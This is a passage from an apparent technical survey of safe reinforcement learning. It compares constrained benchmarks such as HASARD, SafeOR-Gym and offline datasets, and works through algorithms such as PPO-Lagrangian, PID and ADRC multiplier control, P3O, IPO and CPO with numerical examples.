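The off-policy design needs less data, which is useful for driving, where data are expensive to collect. Training took 500,000 steps on SpeedLimit and a million on MetaDrive, compared with the 10 million that Ray and colleagues used for their simpler robots. Off-policy methods can also learn from past driving logs, though Zhang and colleagues left that for future work.

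### Seeing the hazard first

In most navigation tasks, lidar tells the agent where each kind of hazard is. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, removed this help. Their suite, from the lead author of CRAX, uses ViZDoom, a research platform built on the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees only a first-person colour image of 160 by 120 pixels with a 90-degree field of view, so it may have to remember what is behind it. There are six environments, each with three levels:

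| Environment | What earns reward | What adds cost |
|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Delivering weapons to the starting zone | Carrying too much weight |
| Remedy Rush | Collecting health items | Picking up poison |
| Collateral Damage | Hitting distant moving targets with rockets | Harming neutral characters |
| Volcanic Venture | Collecting items on platforms | Standing on lava |
| Precipice Plunge | Descending a cave | Damage from falls |
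| Detonator's Dilemma | Blowing up barrels | Harming neutral characters or itself |

Some of these tasks require prediction as well as recognition. A rocket takes time to arrive, so the agent must judge where the target and the bystanders will be. Higher levels add new mechanics. In Volcanic Venture, for example, the platforms stay still at level 1, change layout at intervals at level 2 and also sway at level 3.

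Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and five variants that take cost into account for 500 million steps each, with five seeds. A run took about two hours. They judged PPO-PID the most effective overall. It adjusts the price on cost using the size, history and rate of change of the violation. The results for Remedy Rush show how the difficulty grows:

| Method | Level 1 return | Level 1 cost | Level 3 return | Level 3 cost |
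|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 50.8 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 68.3 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 28.2 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 36.4 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| PPO-PID | 38.2 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| P3O, a penalty-based method | 37.9 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 4.2 |

PPO-PID kept three quarters of the reward-only return at level 1 but only a quarter at level 3. Subtracting cost from reward produced a moderately useful agent at level 1, but at level 3 the agent collected almost nothing. Reward-only PPO did well at both levels, which shows that agents could learn to collect items from pixels, unlike in CRAX's five failed pixel tasks.

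Agents can behave safely at level 3 and still earn more than these low returns. When Tomilin and colleagues divided 300 million steps equally among the three levels of Remedy Rush, in order, PPO-PID finished level 3 with a return of 18.8 and a cost of 4.9. Its return was 6.7 with the same number of steps on level 3 alone, and 13.5 with the main experiment's 500 million steps. Agents that started on the hardest level had apparently become too cautious before they learned the task.

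Part of HASARD's difficulty is visual. When each type of object had its own flat colour, PPO-PID earned 21% more reward on Armament Burden at a similar cost. In Precipice Plunge, adding a depth channel to the image raised reward-only PPO's return by 34%. Comparisons on HASARD should therefore use the same image-processing network for every algorithm, because otherwise a better visual system could be mistaken for a better safety method.

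### Industrial planning

In a factory or power station, a small change in a decision can make the whole plan impossible, whereas a robot's steering command can usually change a little without much effect. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) therefore turns nine problems from operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, into constrained environments. Two involve scheduling batches in a chemical plant. The others cover switching power stations on and off, expanding an electricity grid, running grid batteries, blending materials, managing a supply chain's stock, maintaining compressors, and scheduling an air separation plant.

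In the first chemical-plant environment, the agent chooses a batch size for each task at every time step. The reward is product revenue minus operating costs, raw material costs and a penalty for unmet demand. If the agent orders a batch of 10 units but has material for only 6, the environment runs a batch of 6 and adds a cost proportional to the 4 units it removed. It also adds 1 to the cost for each stock level outside its permitted range and each unavailable piece of equipment that a task uses.

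This cost partly measures how much the environment had to correct the agent, since the plant never ran the impossible batch. It also adds quantities with different units. Ramanujam and colleagues used a cost limit of 25 in every environment, but 25 units of removed batch size and 25 power-line violations are not equally serious.

Most problems in SafeOR-Gym are deterministic, so Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, can find the highest reward that satisfies every constraint, and researchers can measure algorithms against it. In a robot suite, the highest known safe return is usually the best that any algorithm has reached, so nobody can tell how far even that algorithm is from the optimum.

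Ramanujam and colleagues tested eight constrained algorithms from the OmniSafe library. They defined "reasonable optimality" as coming within 35% of the optimal reward while keeping cost below 25. At least one algorithm met both criteria for supply-chain stock, power-station switching, grid batteries and compressor maintenance, including a version with random breakdowns. None met both for blending or for either chemical-plant environment. TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines TRPO with an adjustable penalty on cost, was the strongest overall. It met the cost limit in five of the eight cases but reached reasonable optimality in only three.

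The threshold is generous, because few plant managers would accept a third less profit than a solver could achieve. The test cases were also small: the power system had five generators and a horizon of 24 hours, and the first chemical-plant case had three tasks. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that the algorithms struggled because a slight change in an action can start a different task or break a limit several periods later. The algorithm then learns little from the gradient about which way to adjust.

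The solver is the better tool for problems like these. A learned policy becomes more attractive when demand, prices or breakdowns are uncertain and decisions must be fast, but SafeOR-Gym tested randomness only in the maintenance environment. The suite is more useful for finding where constrained algorithms fail than for showing that a company should use one.

### Learning from fixed datasets

All the suites described so far let an agent make mistakes while it learns. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a stored dataset and never acts during training. This avoids accidents in training, but the agent may overrate an action that is rare in the data, and it cannot correct the error by trying the action.

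Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built the standard datasets for this setting. The datasets cover 38 tasks, with 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, 8 from Bullet-Safety-Gym and 9 from MetaDrive. They collected the data by training several constrained algorithms on each task while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit. The resulting episodes ranged from cautious ones with little reward to reckless ones with a lot. They then pooled the episodes and removed near-duplicates with similar reward and cost, which left more than 75,000.

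The data therefore come from competent learners with a deliberately wide range of behaviour. Real recordings might cover a much narrower range, for example if all the drivers were careful. Liu and colleagues provide filters that imitate such gaps by deleting certain kinds of episode. Another filter relabels some dangerous episodes as safe and rewarding. CPQ, one of the methods tested, earned much less reward and incurred much more cost on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks when up to 10% of the high-cost episodes were relabelled in this way.

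#### Several limits and a common scale

A method might happen to suit one cost limit and fail at others, so Liu and colleagues tested each method at three. The limits were 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 10, 20 and 40 for the rest. They used three seeds and 20 evaluation episodes at each limit, and put the results on a common scale:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}\qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C+\epsilon}{d+\epsilon}$$

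R is the policy's return, C is its episodic cost, r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task, and d is the cost limit. The small number ε prevents division by zero when d is 0. If recorded returns run from 0 to 1,000, a return of 600 scores 0.6. An episodic cost of 30 under a limit of 20 scores 1.5, and any cost score above 1 means the policy exceeded the limit.

The published tables give the normalised cost averaged over the three limits, which can hide violations. For example, a policy with an episodic cost of 30 whatever the limit would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 under limits of 20, 40 and 80. The average is 0.875, so the policy would count as safe in the tables even though it exceeded the strictest limit by 50%. Listing the three scores separately would show the violation.

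#### The methods and their results

BCQ-Lag considers only actions similar to those in the data and penalizes cost with an adjustable weight. CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. COptiDICE estimates how often the best safe policy would visit each situation compared with the data, and reweights the data to match. CDT (Constrained Decision Transformer) works more like a language model. It reads the recent states and actions together with a target return and a target cost, and predicts the next action, so a user can request a different cost limit without retraining it. The simplest baseline, BC-Safe, copies the actions in the episodes that met the limit.

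| Method | Safety-Gymnasium reward / cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym reward / cost | MetaDrive reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |

Simple copying was the only one of these methods whose average cost was below the limit of 1 on all three suites, though it earned less reward than CDT on each. Liu and colleagues report a cost of 3.38 for it on one of the Circle tasks, which contradicts their claim that it stayed below the limit on every task. CDT had the best overall balance between reward and cost, but its average cost slightly exceeded the limit in two suites. CPQ failed in opposite ways, with a cost more than twelve times the limit on one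 Button task and hardly any driving on MetaDrive.

Liu and colleagues attribute these swings to errors in estimating future cost. In ordinary offline learning, a small error may lower the return only a little. With a cost limit, an underestimate makes a dangerous policy look acceptable, and an overestimate makes the agent give up reward unnecessarily.

A later method reduces this problem by allowing a few careful trials after training. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that CDT's actual cost often differs from its target cost. Their method, PLS, trains CDT offline and then adjusts its return and cost targets. It starts with targets known to be safe, deploys the policy, and measures the return and cost. It then moves only to targets that a statistical model predicts will be safe with high probability.

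PLS was the only one of seven methods to stay under the cost limit of 20 on all nine tasks. On Ant-Circle, it cut CDT's normalised cost from 2.23 to 0.77 while lowering the normalised reward only from 0.47 to 0.41. However, the comparison favours PLS because only PLS could use trials in the environment to correct itself. The nine tasks also excluded Goal, Button and Push, and CDT had often exceeded the cost limit on Button in the earlier benchmark.

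### From simulation to a physical machine

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that safe-control-gym may suit research on moving policies to real robots better than Safety Gym does, because safe-control-gym can simulate the imperfections of real hardware. In a 2022 competition, contestants used it to write controllers to fly the Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor, through a series of gates. The organisers then ran the same code on real drones.

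In *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition*, Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked the simulator by flying each of seven test controllers 30 times. The real paths differed from the simulated ones by less than 5 cm on average. The match was this close partly because the simulator included functions from the drone's own firmware, the controllers sent targets to an onboard controller instead of driving the motors, and cameras around the room tracked the drone's position.

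Performance still changed between simulation and hardware. Teetaert and colleagues set no strict limit on computing time, and they report that slow controllers that needed a lot of computation did better than average in simulation but transferred worse to hardware. This weakness doesn't show up in a simulator that waits for each decision, so comparisons of methods for real machines should also measure how long each method takes to act. The competition is also weak evidence about constrained reinforcement learning, because it was open to any kind of controller. One of the top three teams planned its path geometrically and used a neural network only to estimate the drone's mass.

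Two other experiments tested learned controllers in flight. For *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), researchers trained controllers for Crazyflie drones in simulation with a filter that corrected unsafe actions, then used them to fly real drones around a figure-eight. The method raised returns over standard training by a larger proportion on the real drones than in simulation, though each version flew only five times.

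*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) tests a constrained policy in a more detailed simulator and then on a physical quadrotor, without retraining it. In the more detailed simulator, the drone cut into obstacles by up to 9.7 cm, and the researchers suggest enlarging obstacles during training to allow for such errors. The physical drone repeated 10 of the 100 simulated test cases without touching an obstacle. In a test with 12 goals, the drone reached them all but cut into an obstacle by up to 8 cm on one leg of the flight.

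These results show that a policy trained in simulation can work on a real drone, but they are too few to establish a low accident rate. If a drone completes ten flights without a collision, its true collision rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. All three projects used external motion tracking, so they didn't test whether a drone can find obstacles with its own sensors. Tomilin and colleagues warn that behaviour learned in HASARD would need significant adaptation before real-world use, because the game engine lacks realistic physics.

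## Algorithms that put an adjustable price on cost

The most common way to train a policy under a cost limit is to take a standard algorithm, usually PPO or TRPO, and have it maximise reward minus cost multiplied by an adjustable weight. The algorithm raises the weight while cost is above the limit and lowers it while cost is below. The methods differ mainly in how they set this weight, and most of their typical faults come from adjusting it too late or setting it too high or too low.

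### How PPO and TRPO update a policy

Both algorithms repeatedly run the current policy to collect a batch of experience, estimate which actions turned out better than usual, make those actions more likely and discard the batch. They measure how much better an action is with the advantage A, which is the expected return after taking that action in a given state, minus the expected return from that state under the current policy. A second neural network, the critic, predicts the expected returns used to estimate advantages.

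The hard part is deciding how far to move, because the batch describes the old policy. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, score a new policy on old data by averaging ρA, where ρ is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. This average ignores the fact that a changed policy will also visit different states, so it is accurate only for small changes. In theory, subtracting a penalty on the difference between the two policies guarantees that each update is an improvement. However, the penalty's coefficient is the largest advantage multiplied by 4γ/(1−γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is almost 40,000, which would make the steps tiny. TRPO therefore uses a trust region:

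$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_\theta A\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}},\pi_\theta)\big]\le\delta$$

θ stands for the policy network's parameters, KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and δ is the largest average difference allowed. TRPO solves this approximately, treating the objective as linear and the constraint as quadratic.

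Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give another reason for using a constraint here: no single penalty weight works well across different problems, or even throughout one training run. Ray and colleagues later made much the same argument about penalties on cost. The 2017 paper's own algorithm, PPO, replaces the trust region with a simpler objective:

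$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_\theta A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_\theta,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

If ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose an action 10% of the time, the objective stops improving once the action's probability rises above 12% when its advantage is positive, or falls below 8% when its advantage is negative. PPO can therefore make several passes over a batch with ordinary gradient steps. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it. Clipping removes the incentive for a large change but doesn't prevent one.

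### The Lagrangian objective

With J_R for the expected return and J_C for the expected episodic cost, the Lagrangian combines reward, cost and the limit d using a multiplier λ:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad\lambda\ge 0$$

This can be understood as a game against an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make the total as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can make the total arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy is under the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves only the return. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those that meet the limit.

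In practice, algorithms alternate between two steps. While λ stays fixed, λd is a constant, so the policy step only has to maximise J_R − λJ_C, which any standard algorithm can do. The multiplier step then moves λ against the slope of the Lagrangian, which is −(J_C − d):

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

J_C is now the measured episodic cost and η is the step size. The limit d affects the policy step only through λ.

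PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian carry out the policy step with a second critic, which predicts cost and gives each action a cost advantage A_C alongside its reward advantage A_R. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the library, combines them as follows:

$$A=\frac{A_R-\lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}$$

PPO-Lagrangian puts this A into the clipped objective, and TRPO-Lagrangian puts it into the trust-region problem. The division by 1 + λ follows *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020), which found that a large λ could otherwise cause destabilising changes in the policy. The division makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. At λ = 0 all the weight is on reward, at λ = 1 it is split equally, and at λ = 3.5 about 78% is on cost. The paper also explains that reward and cost have separate critics because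 a single critic trained on reward minus λ times cost would be out of date whenever λ changed quickly.

The order of the steps can vary. OmniSafe's explanation puts the multiplier update after the policy updates, while the comments in its code sample put it before them. When the multiplier is updated first, a batch with a high cost raises it for the policy update that uses that batch; otherwise, the higher multiplier applies only from the next batch.

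### Why cost overshoots and then undershoots

The following numbers are illustrative. The limit d is 25, η is 0.05, λ starts at 0, and the multiplier updates after each of five episodes:

| Episodic cost | Cost minus limit | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | +1.75 | 1.75 |
| 50 | 25 | +1.25 | 3.0 |
| 35 | 10 | +0.5 | 3.5 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 15 | −10 | −0.5 | 3.0 |

Cost falls throughout, but λ keeps rising until cost reaches the limit. λ is then at its peak, so the policy continues to give up reward for safety and cost drops to 15. If cost stayed at 15, λ would need another six updates to return to zero. By the time λ is low enough for the agent to pursue reward again, it may be too low to stop cost from passing the limit, in which case the cycle repeats.

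The oscillations occur because λ is a running total of past violations. Control engineers call this integral control, and Stooke and colleagues recognised its typical lag in their training curves, where λ trailed cost by a quarter of a cycle. A larger η shortens the delay. On Safety Gym's Doggo robot it made the oscillations smaller and faster, but at high settings λ jumped between extremes and the return fell. A small η fits the theory better, since the convergence proofs assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, but it lets the agent break the limit many times before λ takes full effect.

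Step sizes from different libraries are hard to compare because they may apply to different units. Tomilin and colleagues set the multiplier's learning rate to 3 in CRAX, which compares cost per step with d divided by the episode length. In a 1,000-step episode, an excess of 35 is 0.035 per step, so λ rises by 0.105. The same rise in the example above would require an η of 0.003 instead of 0.05.

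Multiplying all rewards by 10 does not change the best policy, but it makes the penalty needed to deter a violation ten times larger. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient at each update. On PointGoal1, learning was then nearly identical when they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10, whereas it differed greatly without the rescaling.

### PID control of the multiplier

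Engineers often steady an integral controller by adding two terms, which makes it a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Stooke and colleagues applied this to λ:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big)$$

- Δ is the current cost minus the limit. This proportional term raises the price as soon as a violation appears and withdraws that part of the price as the violation shrinks.
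- I is the running total of Δ, which the algorithm never lets fall below zero. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian update. It is still needed because the other two terms fade as cost settles at the limit, and some lasting price has to hold it there.
- ∂ is the increase in cost since the previous update, or zero if cost fell. This derivative term can raise the price before the limit is broken. If cost climbs from 10 to 20 and K_D is 0.05, the term adds 0.5 although cost is still under 25.

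With K_I and K_P both at 0.05 and K_D at zero, the five costs in the table would give λ values of 3.5, 4.25, 4.0, 3.5 and 2.5. λ now peaks at the second episode and is already falling when cost reaches the limit. In a real run, the costs would also change because the policy would respond to the different λ values.

Stooke and colleagues explained the steadying effect with a simplified model in which x is the policy's parameters and g(x) is the violation:

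$$\ddot{x}+\big(M+\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}\big)\dot{x}+\alpha\,g(x)\,\nabla g=0$$

This resembles the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, with a strength α set by the integral term. The middle term acts as friction. Without proportional control, β is zero, so the friction depends only on M, the curvature of the reward and cost functions, and may be too weak to stop the swings. Proportional control adds friction that can't be negative. The model assumes smooth updates and an equality constraint, so it explains the effect but doesn't guarantee it in noisy training.

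The experimental results matched the model. On DoggoButton1, one of Safety Gym's harder tasks, proportional control damped most of the oscillation and derivative control removed the initial overshoot. Stooke and colleagues had to smooth both terms because measured costs are noisy. The extent of PID's advantage elsewhere is disputed. In CRAX, PPO-PID violated the cost limit less than PPO-Lagrangian during training but met it on fewer tasks at the end.

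### ADRC: a moving target

A PID controller still reacts to the whole gap between the cost and its limit from the first update. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control, or ADRC.

The first is to replace the fixed limit with a target r(t) that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to d. If cost starts level at 60, the target is:

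$$r(t)=25+35\,(1+c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t}$$

The setting c_r controls how fast the target falls. At c_r = 0.1, with time counted in updates, the target is about 51 after 10 updates, 39 after 20 and 26 after 50. The controller penalizes the agent only when its cost is above the target, so the penalty doesn't build up while cost is falling on schedule.

The second change is an observer, a running estimate of every influence on cost other than λ, including noise and the policy's own learning. The controller adjusts λ to cancel this estimate. With e for cost minus target, the full update is:

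$$\lambda=(k_p+\omega k_d)\,e+(k_d+\omega)\,\dot{e}+\omega k_p\!\int\! e\,dt-\ddot{r}$$

k_p and k_d are control gains, and ω sets how fast the observer adapts. An implementer should start from this formula, because the paper's underlying model, as printed, has a higher λ pushing cost up.

Zhang and colleagues present PID as a special case of their method, though their method is also largely a special case of PID. If the target stays fixed at d, the formula contains only the three PID terms, with gains calculated from k_p, k_d and ω. In practice, the method adds the moving target and a rule that sets ω automatically from recent changes in cost.

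They tested the parts separately using PPO on RacecarGoal, a Goal task with Safety-Gymnasium's steerable car. Training was in violation 84% of the time with the ordinary multiplier, 79% with PID and 33% with the full method. Removing the moving target from the full method raised the figure to 65%, and removing the observer raised it to 54%, so both parts seem to help. The sizes of these effects are uncertain. In the paper's main results, the full method averaged 47% on the same task, with a spread of about 22 points either way. The 33% also comes from the best of five values of c_r, and the worst gave 63%, so the automatic rule for ω still leaves an important setting to choose.

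### Penalties with the limit built in: P3O and IPO

Two other methods build the limit into the penalty itself, so they need no multiplier that accumulates past violations. The algorithm P3O, from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, maximises:

$$L_R(\theta)-\kappa\,\max\{0,\;L_C(\theta)\}$$

L_R is PPO's clipped objective. L_C is the amount by which cost currently exceeds the limit plus the predicted change in cost from the update, on a per-step scale. P3O also clips the cost prediction, but it takes the larger of the clipped and unclipped values, where PPO takes the smaller, so its estimate errs on the high side. If L_C is negative, the penalty is zero and the update is ordinary PPO.

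IPO, from Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, adds a logarithmic barrier to PPO's objective:

$$L_R(\theta)+\frac{\log\big(d-J_C\big)}{t}$$

As cost approaches the limit from below, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. The setting t controls how abruptly this happens. With a large t, the barrier has almost no effect until cost is very close to the limit.

The price that each method puts on one more unit of cost shows how they differ from a fixed weight. In this illustration the limit is 25, and the figures leave out scale factors:

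| Episodic cost | Fixed weight, w = 2 | P3O, κ = 2 | IPO, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 24 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 24.9 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 35 | 2 | 2 | Undefined |

Subtracting cost from reward at a fixed weight penalizes each unit of cost equally, whether the agent is far below the limit or far above it. The method does not use the limit, which is why a single weight was too low for one of Tessler and colleagues' robots and too high for another.

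P3O needs only a large enough κ. Zhang and colleagues proved that if κ is at least as large as the best multiplier, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. The penalty, which applies only above the limit, then outweighs any reward gained by exceeding it. If the best multiplier is 1.5, a κ of 2, 5 or 10 would work. With several limits, κ must be at least as large as the largest of their multipliers, as *CSPO* (2026) explains.

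The designer still doesn't know the best multiplier, and setting κ too high does harm because the possible error from evaluating a new policy on old data grows in proportion to κ. Zhang and colleagues suggest either increasing κ gradually or standardizing all advantages. With standardized advantages, they found that one fixed κ worked well across tasks. CRAX instead starts κ at 0.01, multiplies it by 1.1 when the constraint is violated, and can also multiply it by 0.9, which makes κ another adjustable multiplier. κ takes 49 consecutive increases to reach 1, and the proof doesn't apply while κ is below the best multiplier. Results for "P3O" in CRAX therefore describe this variant, not the method with a fixed κ.

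Liu and colleagues showed that IPO's barrier acts like a multiplier of 1/(t(d − J_C)), and that with m constraints the result is within m/t of the best achievable objective. With one constraint and t = 20, the gap is at most 0.05. They found that a larger t tended to give higher reward and higher cost but slower learning. Because a wider margin always improves the barrier term, IPO continues to lower cost after the agent has met the limit, although the constrained problem only requires the agent to meet it.

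IPO's main weakness is that it needs a starting policy that already meets the limit, or a separate procedure for getting below it (last row of the table). Its penalty uses the logarithm of the margin below the limit, and that logarithm is undefined when the margin is negative. An untrained robot may not meet the limit, and even a safe policy can appear to exceed it in a noisy batch. P3O works from any starting policy, which makes it easier to apply across a benchmark suite.

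### Off-policy versions and the meaning of equal data

Off-policy algorithms can also weight cost by the Lagrange multiplier λ. SAC stores past transitions (the state, action, reward and next state at each step) in a replay buffer and trains critics to predict Q_R, the return after each action. SAC-Lagrangian adds a critic Q_C for future cost and trains the policy to maximise Q_R − λQ_C. TD3-Lagrangian and DDPG-Lagrangian make the same change to TD3 and DDPG, and all three can use a PID-controlled multiplier.

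Implementations differ in the cost they use to update λ. CRAX uses the episodic cost. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes a version in which λ rises when the cost critic's average prediction over states from the buffer exceeds d. This prediction can be on a different scale from the limit. For example, an agent that incurs a cost of 0.05 per step has an episodic cost of 50 over 1,000 steps, twice a limit of 25. A critic with a discount factor of 0.99 would predict only about 5, so λ would fall even though the agent was breaking the limit. Anyone using such an implementation should check that it converts d to the critic's scale.

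Liu and colleagues also offer two reasons why these methods oscillate near the limit. When the policy becomes safe, λ falls, and training for reward makes the policy unsafe again. The critics have also learned mostly from unsafe behaviour, so their predictions may be poor once the policy is safe. Their proposed method, SGPC, tries random changes to an action that the critic predicts to be unsafe, picks a nearby action with a lower predicted cost and trains the policy towards it. It subtracts the average gap between predicted and measured cost to offset the critic's errors. This correction assumes that the error is about the same everywhere, which they acknowledge is only a heuristic.

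Better control of λ may not help much if the critics are the problem. With TD3, replacing PID with Zhang and colleagues' ADRC update cut the violation rate from 70% to 41% on the CarPush task, but only from 73% to 71% on RacecarGoal, a difference within the spread of the runs.

Comparing on-policy and off-policy methods fairly also requires a definition of equal data. Tomilin and colleagues gave PPO, SAC and their Lagrangian versions 500 million environment steps each, but noted that SAC uses each transition many times. In CRAX, 2,048 parallel environments each add one transition, and SAC then makes 32 gradient updates on batches of 1,024. The average number of times it uses each transition, the replay ratio, is:

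$$\frac{32\times 1024}{2048}=16$$

PPO makes six passes over each batch before discarding it, so SAC got more than twice as much training from every step. Doubling SAC's gradient updates would raise its replay ratio to 32 without changing the number of environment steps, so a claim that two methods had equal data is incomplete without the replay ratio. Buffer size also matters. CRAX keeps only the latest million transitions, or 0.2% of the run, so its off-policy agents learn from fairly recent behaviour.

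Which quantity to equalise depends on what is scarce. On a physical robot, reusing stored steps avoids the damage that new ones can cause, so environment steps are the right basis and a high replay ratio is an advantage. In a fast simulator, steps take little time, so computing time is a fairer basis. Comparing by computing time favours PPO on CRAX because its runs finish sooner.

Neither family performed better overall when trained for the same number of steps. SAC-Lagrangian met the cost limit on all four tasks tested and earned far more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on Height. On Goal and the Ant speed-limit task, it earned less reward, and its costs settled at 5.4 and 0.4, well below the limit of 25, so its penalty on cost was probably too high for those tasks.

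## Algorithms that restrict each update, switch goals or change the task

An adjustable multiplier builds up from past violations, so it can be out of date by the time the policy uses it. Several other families of algorithms try to avoid this delay. Some choose updates that should keep cost under the limit immediately, and one alternates between raising reward and lowering cost. Others change the task or correct the agent's actions, so an ordinary algorithm can do the learning.

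### How CPO chooses an update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) adds the cost limit to TRPO's trust-region problem and solves an approximate version of it at every update. After collecting a batch of experience, it estimates how fast the return and the cost change as each parameter of the policy network changes. With g for the slopes of the return and b for the slopes of the cost, it then looks for the best parameter change x:

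$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C+b^{\top}x\le d,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Hx\le\delta$$

J_C is the current policy's measured cost, and H is a matrix that converts a parameter change into an approximate KL divergence between the old and new policies. The first constraint keeps the predicted cost within the limit, and the second is the trust region.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, a current cost of 20 and a cost limit of 25. Raising the first parameter by 1 adds 4 to the return and 10 to the cost, while raising the second by 1 adds 3 to the return and leaves the cost unchanged. The trust region limits each step to length 1. TRPO would raise the parameters by 0.8 and 0.6, which adds 5 to the return but takes the cost to 28. To stay within the cost limit, CPO can raise the first parameter by only 0.5, so it raises the second by 0.87. This adds 4.6 to the return and brings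 the predicted cost to 25.

A real network has thousands of parameters, but with a single cost CPO needs to find only two numbers. One is a price on cost, λ, and the other, μ, sets the length of the step. The solution is:

$$x=\frac{1}{\mu}\,H^{-1}\big(g-\lambda b\big)$$

In the example, λ is about 0.23. Achiam and colleagues' CPO therefore also weights cost by a multiplier, but it recalculates λ from each batch, so there is no accumulated value to reduce later.

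Sometimes no step inside the trust region meets the limit. If the cost in the example were 40, the safest allowed step would lower the first parameter by 1 and bring the cost down only to 30. CPO would ignore reward and take this recovery step, even though the return would fall by 4. From 30, a step inside the trust region can meet the limit, so CPO would go back to its normal update.

Before accepting either kind of step, CPO runs a line search, which shortens the step until the estimates from the batch satisfy the constraints.

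### Why CPO's guarantee may not hold

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) lists three sources of error in this procedure. The batch is only a sample of the policy's behaviour. The linear and quadratic approximations become less accurate as the step gets longer. H is also too large to invert directly, so CPO approximates the result with conjugate gradients, an iterative method. The line search can catch some of these errors, but it can't detect an unrepresentative batch because it uses the same data. If the true cost is 30 but the batch average is 24, CPO will let the cost rise as though the policy had 6 more units of room under the limit than it does.

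Even without these errors, the theory allows some violation. Achiam and colleagues proved that an exact solution of the trust-region problem, starting from a policy within the limit, satisfies:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε_C is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average cost advantage in any state. With common settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C, so if ε_C is 0.1, the new policy could exceed the limit by up to 140. But when each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound excludes no possible cost at these settings. The bound also applies to discounted cost, whereas most benchmarks limit the undiscounted total.

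Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would stay within the limit exactly, but its steps would be too small to be useful. They instead tightened the constraint with a learned estimate of future danger, which almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors in their experiments. Even without this tightening, CPO came close to meeting the limit on those tasks. These results are good evidence that CPO can work, but they come from simple tasks and not from the theorem, and CPO did much worse on Safety Gym.

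### PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP

PCPO, from Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, splits the update into two steps. It first takes TRPO's step for reward, ignoring cost. It then projects the result, which means moving to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. Distance can be measured between the parameters or as a KL difference. In the two-parameter example, the methods compare as follows:

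| Method | Return change, starting cost 20 | Predicted cost | Return change, starting cost 40 | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | +5.0 | 28 | +5.0 | 48 |
| CPO | +4.6 | 25 | −4.0 | 30 |
| PCPO | +3.8 | 25 | −4.2 | 25 |

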